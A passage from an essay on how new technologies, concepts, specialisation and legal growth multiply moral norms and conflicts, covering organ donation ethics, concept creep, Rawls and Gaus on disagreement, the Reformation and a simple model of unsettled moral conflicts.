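A newer technique, normothermic regional perfusion, has raised doubts about the other half of the Act's definition, the loss of circulation. A family decides to withdraw treatment from a patient with no hope of meaningful recovery. Once the heart stops, doctors wait a few minutes to make sure it doesn't restart, then declare death. They then clamp the blood vessels leading to the brain and pump blood through the other organs, which makes more of them fit for transplant.

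The American College of Physicians objected in 2021. According to Deseret News' *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate* (2024), the college argued that if doctors can restart circulation, its loss was not irreversible. The donor would then be dead only because the doctors had cut off blood to the brain.

One reply is to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". *Barriers and solutions for introducing donation after circulatory death (DCD) in Japan* reports that the European Society for Organ Transplantation prefers this wording. Circulation has stopped permanently if it will not restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it. This definition fits ordinary donation after the heart stops, but in the disputed procedure, somebody restarts circulation. Defenders must then say that only circulation to the brain matters, which is close to Bernat's view that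 all death is brain death.

Transplant teams also have to keep blood from reaching the brain. Teams have seen signs of life when it did, transplant surgeon Claire Morgan says in Stein's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*. In November 2026, the network that runs American transplants approved its first national rules for the procedure, effective December 6. Under these rules, surgeons are to clamp the vessels and also cut them above the clamps, so that any blood that gets past drains away. Critics reply that most surgeons already do this, and that the rules don't answer the ethical question.

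### Questions closed and opened

The table lists the main questions that ventilators and transplants raised in the United States.

| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| May doctors disconnect a brain-dead patient's ventilator? | Mostly settled: yes |
| May surgeons take organs from a brain-dead donor whose heart is beating? | Settled: yes, with consent |
| May a family stop the treatment of a living patient in an irreversible coma? | Settled in principle: yes |
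| Must every brain function stop, including hormone control? | Open |
| May a family refuse the test or the diagnosis on religious grounds? | Varies by state |
| Are brain-dead patients dead, or does the law only treat them as dead? | Open |
| May surgeons restart circulation in a donor whom they have declared dead? | Open |

Almost nobody had reason to ask these seven questions before the inventions, and people have since settled about three of them. That fits the complexity argument, but a critic could split or merge the questions and get a different total. The count also doesn't reflect how often each question arises. More than 16,000 Americans donated organs after death in a single year, according to Deseret News, and few of those donations led to a court case. The open questions are harder, but they cause fewer disputes than the settled ones would if they were still open.

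### Giving a kidney to a stranger

An invention can also sit unused because nobody thinks of a good purpose it could serve, or because the people who do think of one seem mad. In *The Unimagined Good*, the scientist and writer Nielsen (2026) asks where new ideas about what is good come from. Nielsen thinks people concentrate too much on choosing the best of the actions they already know about, although someone has to think of an action before anyone can choose it.

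His main example is the donation of a kidney to a stranger. Surgeons first transplanted a kidney successfully in 1954, between identical twins. From the 1960s, drugs that stop the body from rejecting an organ made it easier for unrelated people to donate, but a 1971 paper reported that people viewed offers to strangers as "impulsive, suspect, and repugnant". In 1998, a nurse named Joyce Roush heard about an easier operation and offered the surgeon a kidney for whoever needed one. He was surprised, because all his previous donors had given to a relative or friend. After she donated in 1999, more than 50 people called the hospital to volunteer. At least one anonymous American had donated a kidney to a stranger a month before Roush.

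Zell Kravinsky, a businessman who donated a kidney in 2003, had read that about 1 in 4,000 donors die from the operation. He argued that refusing a kidney to someone who would otherwise die means valuing your own life at 4,000 times theirs.

The calculation assumes that the stranger will certainly die without your kidney and certainly live with it. If your donation raised their chance of survival by 25 percentage points, the ratio would be 1,000 to 1. The calculation also leaves out every harm except death, such as pain, lost time at work and the fears of the donor's family. Kravinsky's wife was furious, and they came close to divorce. Even with these corrections, the stranger probably gains far more than everyone else loses. But a standard of shared well-being doesn't by itself establish how much any one person has to give up for it.

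People have since made several thousand such donations. Nielsen admits that he has not donated and that his medical reasons are partly rationalisation. In 1950, nobody had reason to wonder whether it was wrong to keep both kidneys. Now that people can help strangers this way, they disagree about whether they ought to.

Nielsen suggests several sources of such ideas. One is long, close contact with a moral problem. Roush, whose job was to ask grieving families for organs, had been present at more than a thousand deaths. People can also look for cases that seem strange, or ask what a new technology makes possible. Nielsen says he is dissatisfied with this list, and it has an obvious gap. It draws on people who had admirable ideas and leaves out the many who had the same experiences and thought of nothing new, such as slaveholders, who lived in close contact with slavery all their lives.

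New moral ideas can also have little effect. In a sermon in 379, Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, gave the first known unequivocal condemnation of slavery. He argued that no one could own people made in God's image. Nielsen notes that almost everyone ignored him, and that more than twelve centuries passed before others took up the idea. Other new moral ideas were harmful, such as Aristotle's theory that some people are slaves by nature.

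### New names for old wrongs

Gregory's listeners at least had a word for slavery. People who suffer a wrong with no name may find it harder to complain about it or to learn that others have suffered it too.

In the 1970s, Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because her boss kept forcing his attentions on her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she struggled to explain why she had left. In 1975, she met a group of women led by Lin Farley, who had been comparing their experiences at work. According to a symposium published by the website Syndicate, they considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job" before settling on "sexual harassment", which covered both subtle and blatant behaviour.

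In 1986, the US Supreme Court held that sexual harassment could violate a 1964 law against sex discrimination. The new concept brought an old practice under an accepted norm, which made the law more consistent. But it also raised new questions, such as how severe the behaviour must be and when an employer is responsible for it. Countries answered these questions differently. American law treated sexual harassment mainly as discrimination by employers, whereas France made it a crime in 1992, at first only when the offender abused a position of authority.

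"Genocide" has a similar history. The Polish-Jewish lawyer Raphael Lemkin published the word in 1944 to describe the destruction of a people, and the United Nations adopted a convention against it in 1948. More than 150 countries have joined it. Nielsen discusses the philosopher Hannah Arendt's claim that the Nazis had invented a new type of crime that went beyond mass murder. He notes precedents in Armenia, Namibia and the Caucasus, so people had committed genocide before the word existed. Arendt also warned that once people have committed a new type of crime, others are more likely to repeat it.

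It is hard to tell how much the word "genocide" contributed to agreement. People already condemned massacres, and the discovery of the Nazi camps might have led to a treaty under another name. But Lemkin did single out a particular aim, destroying a group, that older laws against murder did not mention.

People came to dispute what counts as genocide. The Genocide Convention protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, but its drafters left out political ones. The Khmer Rouge killed well over a million Cambodians in the 1970s, many of them as supposed political enemies, and those killings fall outside the definition. In 2018, a court convicted two of the movement's leaders of genocide, but only for crimes against ethnic and religious minorities. Governments can also agree that genocide is wrong and still avoid applying the word. American officials avoided it for weeks during the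 1994 killings in Rwanda, partly because they feared that using it would increase pressure to intervene.

### Whether concepts discover wrongs or shape them

The philosopher Matthew Congdon discusses both words in his book *Moral Articulation*. He argues that people who coin a moral concept both discover a wrong that already existed and help to make it what it is. Calling the sea stormy doesn't change the sea, but two friends who come to see their feelings for each other as love may begin to feel and act differently. Congdon calls this articulation, and thinks new moral concepts can change a whole society in the same way.

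He thinks the humiliation and anger of women like Wood existed before anyone said "sexual harassment", and already justified criticism of their bosses. But once the concept spread, it changed how people understood work, sex and respect, and so made new ways of living well possible. He contrasts this with the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams's view that people could always have used concepts such as justice and dignity to condemn the subordination of women, but misinterpreted those concepts or failed to act on them.

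If Moody-Adams is right, societies that share these basic concepts could eventually converge on how to apply them. But two societies that develop different concepts might come to need different things to flourish if Congdon is right, and the order in which they coined the concepts could affect where each ends up. Some facts about suffering would still constrain both societies.

In the Syndicate symposium, where three philosophers question parts of Congdon's theory, Linh Mac doubts that people who suffer a wrong are as unable to describe it as he suggests. Wood could already complain of "unwanted kisses", a phrase that describes both the boss's behaviour and her attitude to it. Some women who receive unwanted sexual attention also decline to call it harassment. Congdon accepts that such intermediate descriptions exist, but replies that he is mainly interested in how a society interprets itself,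 and that both the behaviour and the attitude belong to the society. Mac's example is good evidence against exaggerating what Wood failed to understand, but it doesn't refute the claim that the new concept changed what happened afterwards.

Mark Hopwood objects to the standard by which Congdon judges such changes. Congdon grounds morality in what human beings need to flourish, but also says that human life changes as our concepts do. Hopwood imagines a future in which some people can read minds or avoid ageing and others can't. In that future, telling everyone to be good human beings would mean taking sides. Like the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, he thinks we need an idea of goodness that stands above any particular idea of humanity.

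Congdon replies that "good" always means good for some kind of creature, but says this describes only the form of moral judgements. What kind of creature we are remains a moral question, and people can answer it differently. He adds that Murdoch's idea of goodness either never changes, which would give morality the unchanging core he wants to avoid, or gives no guidance in particular cases. So Hopwood's alternative has a similar difficulty, but we still need a way to tell whether a change in human life is an improvement.

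Kristina Gehrman argues that we may find out what a new institution does only when it is too late. She mentions people who opposed same-sex marriage because they thought marriage itself was oppressive and did not want gay couples drawn into it. Nobody could test their prediction until many same-sex couples had married, and by then it would be too late to undo the change. Congdon agrees that people may rebuild their lives around bad concepts, not just be misled by them. Their exchange gives a reason to expect exploration to produce lasting moral problems, since a society may depend on a new institution before anyone knows its effects.

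### Many norms from a few elements

A society can also get new norms by combining old ones. In *Moral Molecules* (2022), Curry, Mark Alfano and two colleagues treated the seven cooperative behaviours from Curry's earlier study as elements. For each of the 21 possible pairs, they proposed a norm that combines the two elements and found an example in scholarly or popular writing.

| Elements | Proposed combination |
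|---|---|
| Family and respect for superiors | Filial piety |
| Family and returning injuries | Blood revenge |
| Group and bravery | Patriotism |
| Fairness and property | Queuing |
| Family and fairness | Gavelkind, a custom of dividing land equally among sons |
| Family and property | Primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest |

The last two rows show how people who agree on elements can still come into conflict. A father with one farm and three sons can't both divide the farm equally and leave it all to the eldest, though both customs express care for family. Combinations of three elements would add 35 possibilities, and there are 127 combinations in all, counting single elements.

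But suitable examples were easy to find, because the researchers chose them knowing which pair of values each had to illustrate, and many norms would fit more than one pair. Queuing, for instance, could just as well combine fairness with respect for those who came first. The 21 examples show that a few values could generate a long moral code, but not that actual codes developed this way.

### Concepts that expand

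Old concepts can also expand to cover new cases. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argues that since the 1970s psychologists have widened their concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice to include different kinds of behaviour and milder cases. Researchers first used "bullying" for repeated, deliberate aggression against a weaker child. Later they applied it to adults at work and to messages online, and some dropped the requirement that the aggression be repeated or deliberate.

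Haslam's original evidence was a review of how psychologists had defined these six terms, and one could object that he picked ones that suited his theory. Later studies of large collections of text have had mixed results. He and his colleagues found that "trauma" had spread to a wider and milder range of contexts. In a 2023 study, they expected "anxiety" and "depression" to show the same shift toward milder contexts. Instead, in more than 133 million words of psychology abstracts and a larger collection of general American writing, the words near both terms had become more severe between 1970 and 2018.

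People can be right to expand a concept. When they began to count emotional cruelty as abuse, they may have recognised a harm that others had wrongly tolerated, as Farley's group did with harassment. Haslam acknowledges this benefit, but worries that people may also come to treat ordinary unhappiness as injury or illness. Expansion can also divide people, because two people who both condemn bullying may disagree about whether any took place. In surveys, people who define these concepts broadly tend to be more liberal.

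David Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, looked for a more general cause. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half the dots were blue throughout for one group, while the share of blue dots fell to 6% for another. As blue dots became rare, people in the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them, or offered them money to be consistent. In a similar experiment, people began to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening faces became rare.

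In the experiment closest to morality, people acted as an ethics committee and decided whether to allow 240 proposed scientific studies. Other people had already rated how ethical the proposals were. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, the participants began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have accepted earlier. If people judge real behaviour in this way, moral progress may be hard to notice, because they find new things to condemn as the worst things disappear.

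Levari and colleagues don't assume that such shifts are always errors. When ripe yellow bananas run out, it makes sense for a shopper to accept speckled ones. But a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault just because assaults have become rarer.

One explanation is that people judge cases relative to others they have seen recently. Suppose a committee receives nine proposals with harm scores from 1 to 9 and rejects the worst third (7, 8 and 9). If researchers stop submitting proposals that score above 6, the committee will start rejecting those that score 5 and 6, even though nobody has changed their mind about what counts as harm. In a 2022 paper, Levari himself argued that an older theory of this kind could explain the effect. If so, people's answers might shift in an experiment without any lasting change in their moral concepts.

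The effect also depends on whether people learn of their mistakes. A 2021 study by Levari, Wanyi Lyu and three others varied the feedback in tasks like the one with the dots. When people learned after each answer whether it was correct, they tended to make the opposite error and miss rare targets, as people often do when they search images for something unusual. Experimenters can give this feedback because they know the dots' colours, but giving it to an ethics committee would require first deciding which of the disputed proposals are unethical.

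## How larger and more specialised societies multiply moral codes

Norms can multiply even when nobody invents anything, because people do different kinds of work. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893) that people compete more intensely as populations grow and contact between people increases, and that they can escape this competition by specialising. For example, a shoemaker and a hatter can work on the same street without taking each other's customers.

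### Rules for each occupation

Specialists face problems that other people don't, so they develop their own rules. In *Professional Ethics and Civic Morals*, Durkheim notes that doctors sometimes have a duty to hide the truth, while people in other professions have the opposite duty. Outsiders rarely notice when someone breaks such a rule, so each occupation has to enforce its own.

Meanwhile, the rules that everyone shares become more abstract. In a village where everyone farms the same way, people can agree in detail on what to eat, what to wear and when to rest. A rule that has to suit farmers, surgeons and soldiers must leave out most of that detail. Durkheim says in *Division of Labor, Book 1*, Oregon State University's abridged text of his book, that individual reflection plays a larger role when rules are more general and abstract. So two people can accept the same rule but disagree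 about what it requires.

Durkheim also thought that members of modern societies would come to share a reverence for the individual person, which is close to a moral standard of shared well-being. In his account, a society can move towards that standard while the moral codes of its occupations become more different.

His main evidence was that ancient legal codes mostly set punishments for offenders, whereas modern ones mostly require people to repair the damage, for example by paying compensation. He took this as a sign that fewer acts now outrage everybody. Richard Schwartz and James Miller contradicted him in 1964. They compared 51 societies and found that even very simple ones often settled disputes through compensation, while police forces existed only where people had specialised a good deal.

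Durkheim's claim about occupations is much easier to confirm than this history, and doesn't depend on it. Doctors, lawyers, journalists and accountants all have written codes that apply only to their own profession. The lawyer whose client lied under oath had conflicting duties only because she was a lawyer.

### Why free people keep disagreeing

The American philosopher John Rawls argues that people who are free to think for themselves will disagree about much more than the duties of their occupations. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he claims that free institutions normally lead people to adopt many reasonable but incompatible religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. In a later essay, *Public Reason Revisited*, he calls this diversity a basic feature of democracy.

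Rawls attributes the disagreement to six "burdens of judgment", difficulties that affect even careful and honest people. A law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets can illustrate them.

1. The evidence is complex and conflicting. Helmets save lives, but some riders may take more risks when they wear one.
2. People who agree on what matters can weigh it differently, as when both sides care about safety and freedom.
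3. Concepts are vague in hard cases. It is unclear whether injured riders harm others by using public hospitals.
4. People's experiences affect how they judge. A nurse in an emergency ward and a lifelong rider have seen different things.
5. There are different kinds of moral considerations on each side, which are hard to compare. A Sikh may have a religious duty to wear a turban, which a helmet won't fit over.
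6. No society can make room for every value, so people have to give some of them up.

The fourth burden is the one that grows with a society's size and complexity. Rawls says that people in a modern society hold so many different positions, and belong to so many different groups, that their experiences differ enough to make them judge differently. Disagreement can then add to the moral code itself, as when Britain exempted Sikhs in turbans from its motorcycle helmet law in 1976.

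Rawls's evidence is mostly history and common experience. He argues that whole societies have kept to a single doctrine only when governments used force against dissenters, as the Inquisition did. This fits the history of Europe, but the burdens of judgement seem to predict too much disagreement. They also affected judgements about slavery, yet people in free countries now agree that it is wrong. Rawls could answer that no reasonable doctrine permits slavery, but then some of the agreement comes from how he defines "reasonable".

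Gerald Gaus, an American philosopher who developed Rawls's ideas, thought that even Rawls had underestimated the disagreement. In *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order* (2018), Gaus divides a moral outlook into six parts: a person's values, how they revise those values, the categories into which they sort the world, the options they consider, their predictions, and how they rank the results. If there are ten reasonable positions on each part, and people can combine them freely, there are a million reasonable outlooks. Even if everyone agreed on values, 100,000 would remain.

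Gaus uses abortion to show how categories can divide people. Many opponents of abortion place embryos in the category of beings with souls, a category that many supporters of abortion rights don't use. He thinks the two sides would still disagree if they had the same values. His figure of a million outlooks is probably far too high, because it assumes that people's positions on the six parts are independent, while people who believe that embryos have souls tend to share other views too.

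### Diversity that creates more diversity

Rawls explains why disagreement lasts, and Gaus adds that diversity creates more diversity. In *The Open Society and Its Complexities*, he borrows the idea of a niche from ecology. A new species creates opportunities for others that eat it, live on it or shelter under it. People who take up a new occupation or way of life also create opportunities for others. Once people drove cars, others could become mechanics, driving instructors or motel owners, and each of these occupations made further ones possible.

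Gaus concludes that this process is very hard to stop. The Niskanen Center's *Can open societies survive* quotes him as saying that if someone blocks one avenue of diversity, others appear.

The mechanism is plausible for occupations, but moral codes may not multiply as fast, because a motel owner and an innkeeper can follow much the same rules. Goodin (2023), reviewing Gaus's *The Open Society and Its Complexities*, objects to Gaus's assumption that people who return favours and punish cheats will constantly look for new ways to cooperate. Someone can be willing to return a favour without seeking out new partners. Goodin also thinks that people who cooperate for strategic reasons would form clubs and exclude anyone too weak to help or harm them, just as the raiders could ignore the interests of weak villages.

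Gaus thinks diversity can sometimes make agreement on rules easier, because people differ in how much a disagreement matters to them. Suppose 100 people have to choose between two rules, and everyone does better if they all follow the same one. At first, 52 follow rule X, and the other 48 follow rule Y, which they think is better. Supporters of X won't switch while they are in the majority.

- If each of the 48 would switch only when at least 60 people followed X, nobody would switch.
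- If 12 of them would switch at 50, 12 at 60, 12 at 70 and 12 at 80, the number following X would rise to 64, then 76, then 88 and finally 100.

Supporters of Y in the second group are more stubborn, with an average threshold of 65, but the group still ends up with a single rule. Gaus built a computer model in which people differ in a similar way about when to compromise. According to the Niskanen Center, he regarded it as a "proof of concept", not an accurate description of society.

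The 48 who switched still think Y is the better rule. Everyone might have followed Y if a few more people had started with it, so the outcome is path-dependent, meaning it depends on the starting point and the order of events. Goodin quotes Gaus as saying that a society with such diverse outlooks won't converge on many moral rules.

### Norms that acquire new functions

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher offers a different reason why moral codes grow. He starts with small groups of humans about fifty thousand years ago, who cared about one another enough to live together but not enough to avoid constant quarrels. Kitcher calls these lapses in caring "altruism failures", and he thinks people first made moral rules to remedy them. Rules about sharing food, for example, could help people live together more peacefully.

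Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Ethical Project* explains that new functions then developed from the original one. Peaceful groups could divide their work and produce more, which required further rules about roles and property. People also came to value these rules for helping them live richer lives.

The new functions cause the conflict. Suppose a village lets each family keep whatever it grows, to encourage people to dig irrigation channels. The harvest improves, but after a few generations, some families have full granaries while others go hungry. The rule that helped to produce more food now makes it harder to share, and sharing food was the original purpose of having rules. If the village adds an exception for famines, it also has to decide what counts as a famine.

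Each solution changes how people live, which leads to new problems. *Kitcher's Revolutionary Reasoning Inversion in Ethics* (Clavien, 2012) quotes Kitcher's description of ethics as "permanently unfinished". This is close to the complexity argument, but Kitcher also believes in moral progress, which he sees as fulfilling these functions better. He thinks the original function should keep its priority because people still neglect one another's needs.

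The evidence is limited because there are no records of moral discussions from fifty thousand years ago. Kitcher draws on research on other primates and present-day foragers, but Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that parts of his history are more speculative. *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* objects that he is inconsistent about morality's original function. At first, he says it was to remedy altruism failures to avoid the social harm they cause. But a group could also avoid that harm by silencing the people who complain. Unless the original function includes meeting those people's needs, giving it priority does not lead to shared well-being.

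### How printing divided Western Christianity

The Reformation, which divided Western Christianity into Catholic and Protestant churches in the sixteenth century, is a good test of these theories because it followed a huge improvement in communication. After a church council burned the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus in 1415, his movement remained largely confined to Bohemia. A few decades later, Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz. When Martin Luther wrote his criticisms of the Church in 1517, printers in several cities published them within weeks.

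The economist Jared Rubin estimated in 2014 that having a printing press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. Printing spread outwards from Mainz, so he used each city's distance from it to reduce the chance that some other feature of the cities explained the difference. Many princes also had political and financial reasons to support the reformers, such as the chance to seize church lands.

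Protestants were soon arguing with one another too. In 1529, Luther met the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli in Marburg. Their host, Philip of Hesse, wanted an alliance against the Catholic powers, so both men had good reason to agree. They debated for several days, using the same Bible, and accepted fourteen of fifteen articles. They could not agree on part of the fifteenth, whether Christ's body is physically present in the bread and wine of communion, and no alliance followed.

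The differences were moral as well as theological. Western church law had forbidden priests to marry and had not allowed couples to divorce and remarry. Luther, a former monk, married a former nun in 1525, and in the same year Zurich set up a court that could grant divorces for adultery. The Catholic Church reaffirmed both rules at the Council of Trent in 1563. Societies that had shared these norms for centuries now had opposing ones, and the gap lasted a long time. Mainly Catholic Ireland did not vote to legalise divorce until 1995.

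### How toleration developed

Rulers and their subjects fought over religion for more than a century. In Germany, the Peace of Augsburg (1555) let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory. Subjects who disagreed could emigrate. The treaty did not protect other Protestants, such as Calvinists. The Thirty Years' War began in 1618 and killed several million people, mostly through hunger and disease. The treaties that ended it in 1648 protected Calvinists too. They also required Catholics and Protestants in the empire's parliament to meet separately and negotiate on religious questions, so that neither side could outvote the other.

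A few people had defended toleration on principle much earlier. After Geneva burned Michael Servetus for heresy in 1553, the scholar Sebastian Castellio wrote that killing a man is not defending a doctrine but killing a man. But most rulers accepted toleration only when they could not win. Rawls calls such an arrangement a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side would break if it became strong enough. In France, for example, Henry IV granted Protestants limited rights of worship and control of fortified towns in 1598. A later government took away their military power, and in 1685 Louis XIV abolished their remaining rights.

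Elsewhere, toleration lasted long enough for people to come to believe in it. England's Toleration Act of 1689 allowed most Protestants to worship outside the official church, but not Catholics, who gained similar freedom a century later. Trade may have helped. Voltaire wrote in the 1730s that at the London stock exchange, Jews, Muslims and Christians dealt with one another as if they shared a religion, and called only bankrupts "infidels". The Catholic Church recognised a general right to religious freedom in 1965.

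These events count against the simplest version of the convergence argument, because moral differences grew for several generations after communication improved. People used print to find others who agreed with them and to attack those who did not, much as in the models where people stop listening to opinions far from their own.

A defender of convergence can reply that medieval agreement was never real convergence, because it rested partly on the threat of burning, and that print exposed disagreement that had been dangerous to express. This reply is strong for people who had doubts before 1517, but weaker for the many disagreements that nobody had thought of until reformers started to argue about them.

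People eventually came to agree on how to live with disagreement, a moral norm that serves those it affects much better than persecution did. But this convergence took centuries, and much of it came from exhaustion and military stalemate rather than persuasion. Agreement on the original dispute took even longer. In 1999, the Catholic Church and the Lutheran World Federation declared that they agreed on the basic truths about how God saves sinners, the doctrine over which Luther had broken with Rome. By then, churches were dividing over other questions, such as the ordination of women and the blessing of same-sex couples.

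### The growth of laws and rights

No one has counted the norms of a whole society, but researchers have measured its written laws. In *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*, Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020) analysed every federal statute in force in the United States and Germany in each year from 1994 to 2018, counting words, structural units such as chapters and sections, and references between sections.

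| | United States, 1994 | United States, 2018 | Growth | Germany, 1994 | Germany, 2018 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 14.0 million | 21.2 million | 51% | 4.5 million | 7.4 million | 64% |
| Structural units | 452,400 | 828,100 | 83% | 120,600 | 161,400 | 34% |
| Cross-references | 58,000 | 88,600 | 53% | 76,900 | 139,100 | 81% |

Both bodies of law grew by more than half in 24 years, although both countries already had fully developed legal systems. The evidence is weaker that the laws also became more interconnected for their size. American statutes contained about 4 cross-references per thousand words at the start and end of the period, while the German figure rose from about 17 to 19.

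Katz and colleagues attribute most of the growth to the expansion of welfare programmes and the taxes that pay for them. This partly supports the convergence argument, since two countries with different legal traditions were both adding rules about people's welfare. Sometimes the law changed focus without much new text. In the United States, rules about national forests became more closely linked to laws on conservation and less closely to those on forestry and mining.

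The study is limited evidence about morality because many tax rules have little moral content, and the figures cover only two rich countries over a short period. The figures also measure net growth, so they don't count sections that lawmakers added and later repealed. They also omit regulations, the detailed rules that government agencies make. A follow-up, *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021), included regulations for 1998 to 2019 and found that they drove the growth of American law, while statutes drove the growth of German law.

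International human rights law has grown too, but it is harder to say by how much. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) has 30 articles. American law professor Eric Posner argues that the number of rights has grown enormously without much effect on how governments behave. *Paper Rights*, Berlatsky's review of Posner's book, reports 20 rights listed by treaty in 1975 and around 300 four decades later, while Swissinfo's *Are human rights in crisis?* gives Posner's total as 400. *The Proliferation of "Human Rights"*, by the campaign group UN Watch, counts 676 provisions. The Freedom Rights Project, a research group, counted 1,377 provisions in 64 United Nations and Council of Europe agreements.

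The totals differ because people count different things. The right to education, for example, appears in separate treaties on children and on disabled people, so one could count it once or several times. Swissinfo doubts that the newer treaties weaken the older rights, because many of these treaties apply existing rights to groups that governments had neglected. Each such treaty adds provisions but also commits more governments to the same norms, so a longer list can be a sign of convergence.

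Critics nevertheless warn of "inflation". According to Washington Monthly's *Too much human rights work* (2013), Jacob Mchangama and Guglielmo Verdirame compared human rights to a currency that loses value as governments issue more, and said that human rights sometimes give dictatorships cover. Theilen (2021), in *The inflation of human rights*, replies that this objection offers no specific criteria for deciding which rights are too many.

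### Why more rules need not mean more conflicts

Two rules conflict only if both apply in the same situation. Suppose a society has five occupations, each with ten rules. The fifty rules form 1,225 pairs, but if each person has only one occupation, only 225 of those pairs (45 for each occupation) can bind the same person. The other 1,000 can't give anyone conflicting duties, though they can still lead to conflict between people in different occupations. For example, a police officer may have a duty to find a wounded suspect whom a doctor has a duty not to identify.

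New legal rules can also remove conflicts, as an exception to the rule about keeping promises does. For example, Section 40 of the German Civil Code lists rules for associations that an association's own articles can override, and names another that they cannot. By Katz and colleagues' measures, this section makes the law more complex, because it adds words and several cross-references. But without it, an association's members could easily argue over whether to follow their own articles or the Code.

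Other additions do create conflicts. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) protects freedom of expression in one article and, in the next, requires states to ban the advocacy of racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination or violence. American law protects much of this speech, so the United States ratified the treaty on condition that it would not have to restrict free speech. A count of provisions would treat both articles like Section 40, even though they conflict with each other.

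### Thin and thick morality

*Thick and Thin* (Walzer 2019, first published in 1994) offers defenders of convergence a way to accept that moral codes are multiplying. Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, begins by recalling that in 1989 he watched on television as people marched through Prague with signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He knew little about Czech politics, but he understood at once that they wanted an end to official lies and arbitrary arrests. He would gladly have marched with them, though he did not expect to agree with them about how to run a health service or divide up wealth.

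Walzer calls what he shared with the marchers a thin morality, which includes objections to murder, torture, deceit and tyranny. A thick morality is all the moral ideas a society has developed through its own history. On this view, new laws and occupational codes add to thick moralities, while the thin one can stay the same or even expand. Gaus similarly says that people have come to agree that racial discrimination is wrong, while disputes about sex, religion and the role of the state have deepened.

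The distinction shows that the two arguments are compatible, but it gives only limited support to the convergence argument. As Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* explains, Walzer sees thin morality as a set of features that recur in different thick moralities. He does not think that people first agreed on a thin morality and then added to it. These features may have recurred for thousands of years, as Curry and colleagues' seven cooperative behaviours perhaps did, so the convergence argument needs evidence that thin morality has grown. The ban on slavery and the spread of religious toleration are good candidates for such growth, and many national constitutions now contain similar lists of rights.

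Thin agreement can also be empty, since almost anyone would march for justice, including people who want opposite things. Durkheim would expect shared rules to become vaguer as societies become more diverse. A shared norm has more substance if it forbids something that people in power want to do. By this test, agreement against torture has more substance than agreement on justice. More than 170 states have joined the United Nations convention against torture, which allows no exceptions, even in wartime. Police in many of those states still torture prisoners, but their governments usually deny it rather than defend it.

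## Whether conflicts between norms appear faster than they are settled

The complexity argument depends on whether moral conflicts appear faster than people settle them. If they do, unsettled conflicts will keep piling up. The growth of laws doesn't show which rate is higher.

### How a backlog grows or levels off

Let C be the number of unsettled conflicts at the start of a year, A the number that appear during the year, and R the number that people settle. Then:

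C next year = C + A − R

Suppose that each year 12 new conflicts appear and people settle a fifth of those open at the start of the year. The table shows two imaginary societies, one that starts with no conflicts and one that starts with 200.

| Year | Starting from 0 | Starting from 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 172 |
| 5 | 40 | 106 |
| 10 | 54 | 75 |
| 20 | 59 | 62 |

Both approach 60, because at that level people settle 12 conflicts a year, a fifth of the backlog, and 12 new ones appear. If each year *a* new conflicts appear and people settle a share *s* of the backlog, the backlog levels off at *a*/*s*, so a steady stream of new conflicts is not enough to make it grow forever.

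The result depends on people settling more conflicts when more are open. If they can settle at most 10 a year and 12 new ones appear each year, the backlog will grow by 2 a year indefinitely. Some institutions seem to have limited capacity. The United States Supreme Court decided about 150 cases a year in the early 1980s and has decided about 60 a year recently, although federal law has grown. But lower courts, legislatures and ordinary people settle conflicts too, and nobody knows their combined capacity.

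Settling one conflict can also cause another, as happened with the legal definition of brain death. If each settlement causes half a new conflict on average, the backlog in the example levels off at 120 instead of 60. If each causes 0.9 of a conflict, it levels off at 600. At 1 or more, it never levels off. So the complexity argument doesn't depend on inventions coming faster and faster, as long as each settlement causes at least one new conflict on average.

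### How many norms can conflict with one another

New conflicts could also appear at an increasing rate because each new norm has more existing norms to conflict with. A set of n norms contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of norms from 10 to 20 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 45 to 190.

Suppose a society adds one norm a year, and any two norms have a 2% chance of conflicting. When it has 100 norms, the next one brings 2 new conflicts on average, and when it has 1,000, the next one brings 20. If people settle a fifth of the open conflicts each year, about 10 will be open at 100 norms and about 100 at 1,000. The number of open conflicts keeps growing, but it stays at about one for every ten norms.

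If each new norm can conflict with only four others, however many there are, the society adds 0.08 conflicts a year and the backlog of unsettled conflicts levels off at 0.4. Rules for different occupations rarely bind the same person, so counting every pair of norms greatly overstates how many could conflict. Written law also suggests that links between rules grow more slowly than the number of pairs. Cross-references in American statutes grew about as fast as the text, whereas the number of possible pairs would have grown more than twice as fast. But nobody has checked whether conflicts follow the same pattern as cross-references.

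Counting pairs also misses conflicts that appear only among three or more norms. If a hospital has two free beds and has promised one to each of three patients, it can keep any two of the promises but not all three. Going from ten norms to twenty raises the number of possible groups of three from 120 to 1,140.

### Consistent people, inconsistent groups

A society can adopt inconsistent norms even if each of its members is consistent. Suppose a town can afford a hospice, a nursery or a homeless shelter, and its voters fall into three equal groups.

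| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospice | Nursery | Shelter |
| 2 | Nursery | Shelter | Hospice |
| 3 | Shelter | Hospice | Nursery |

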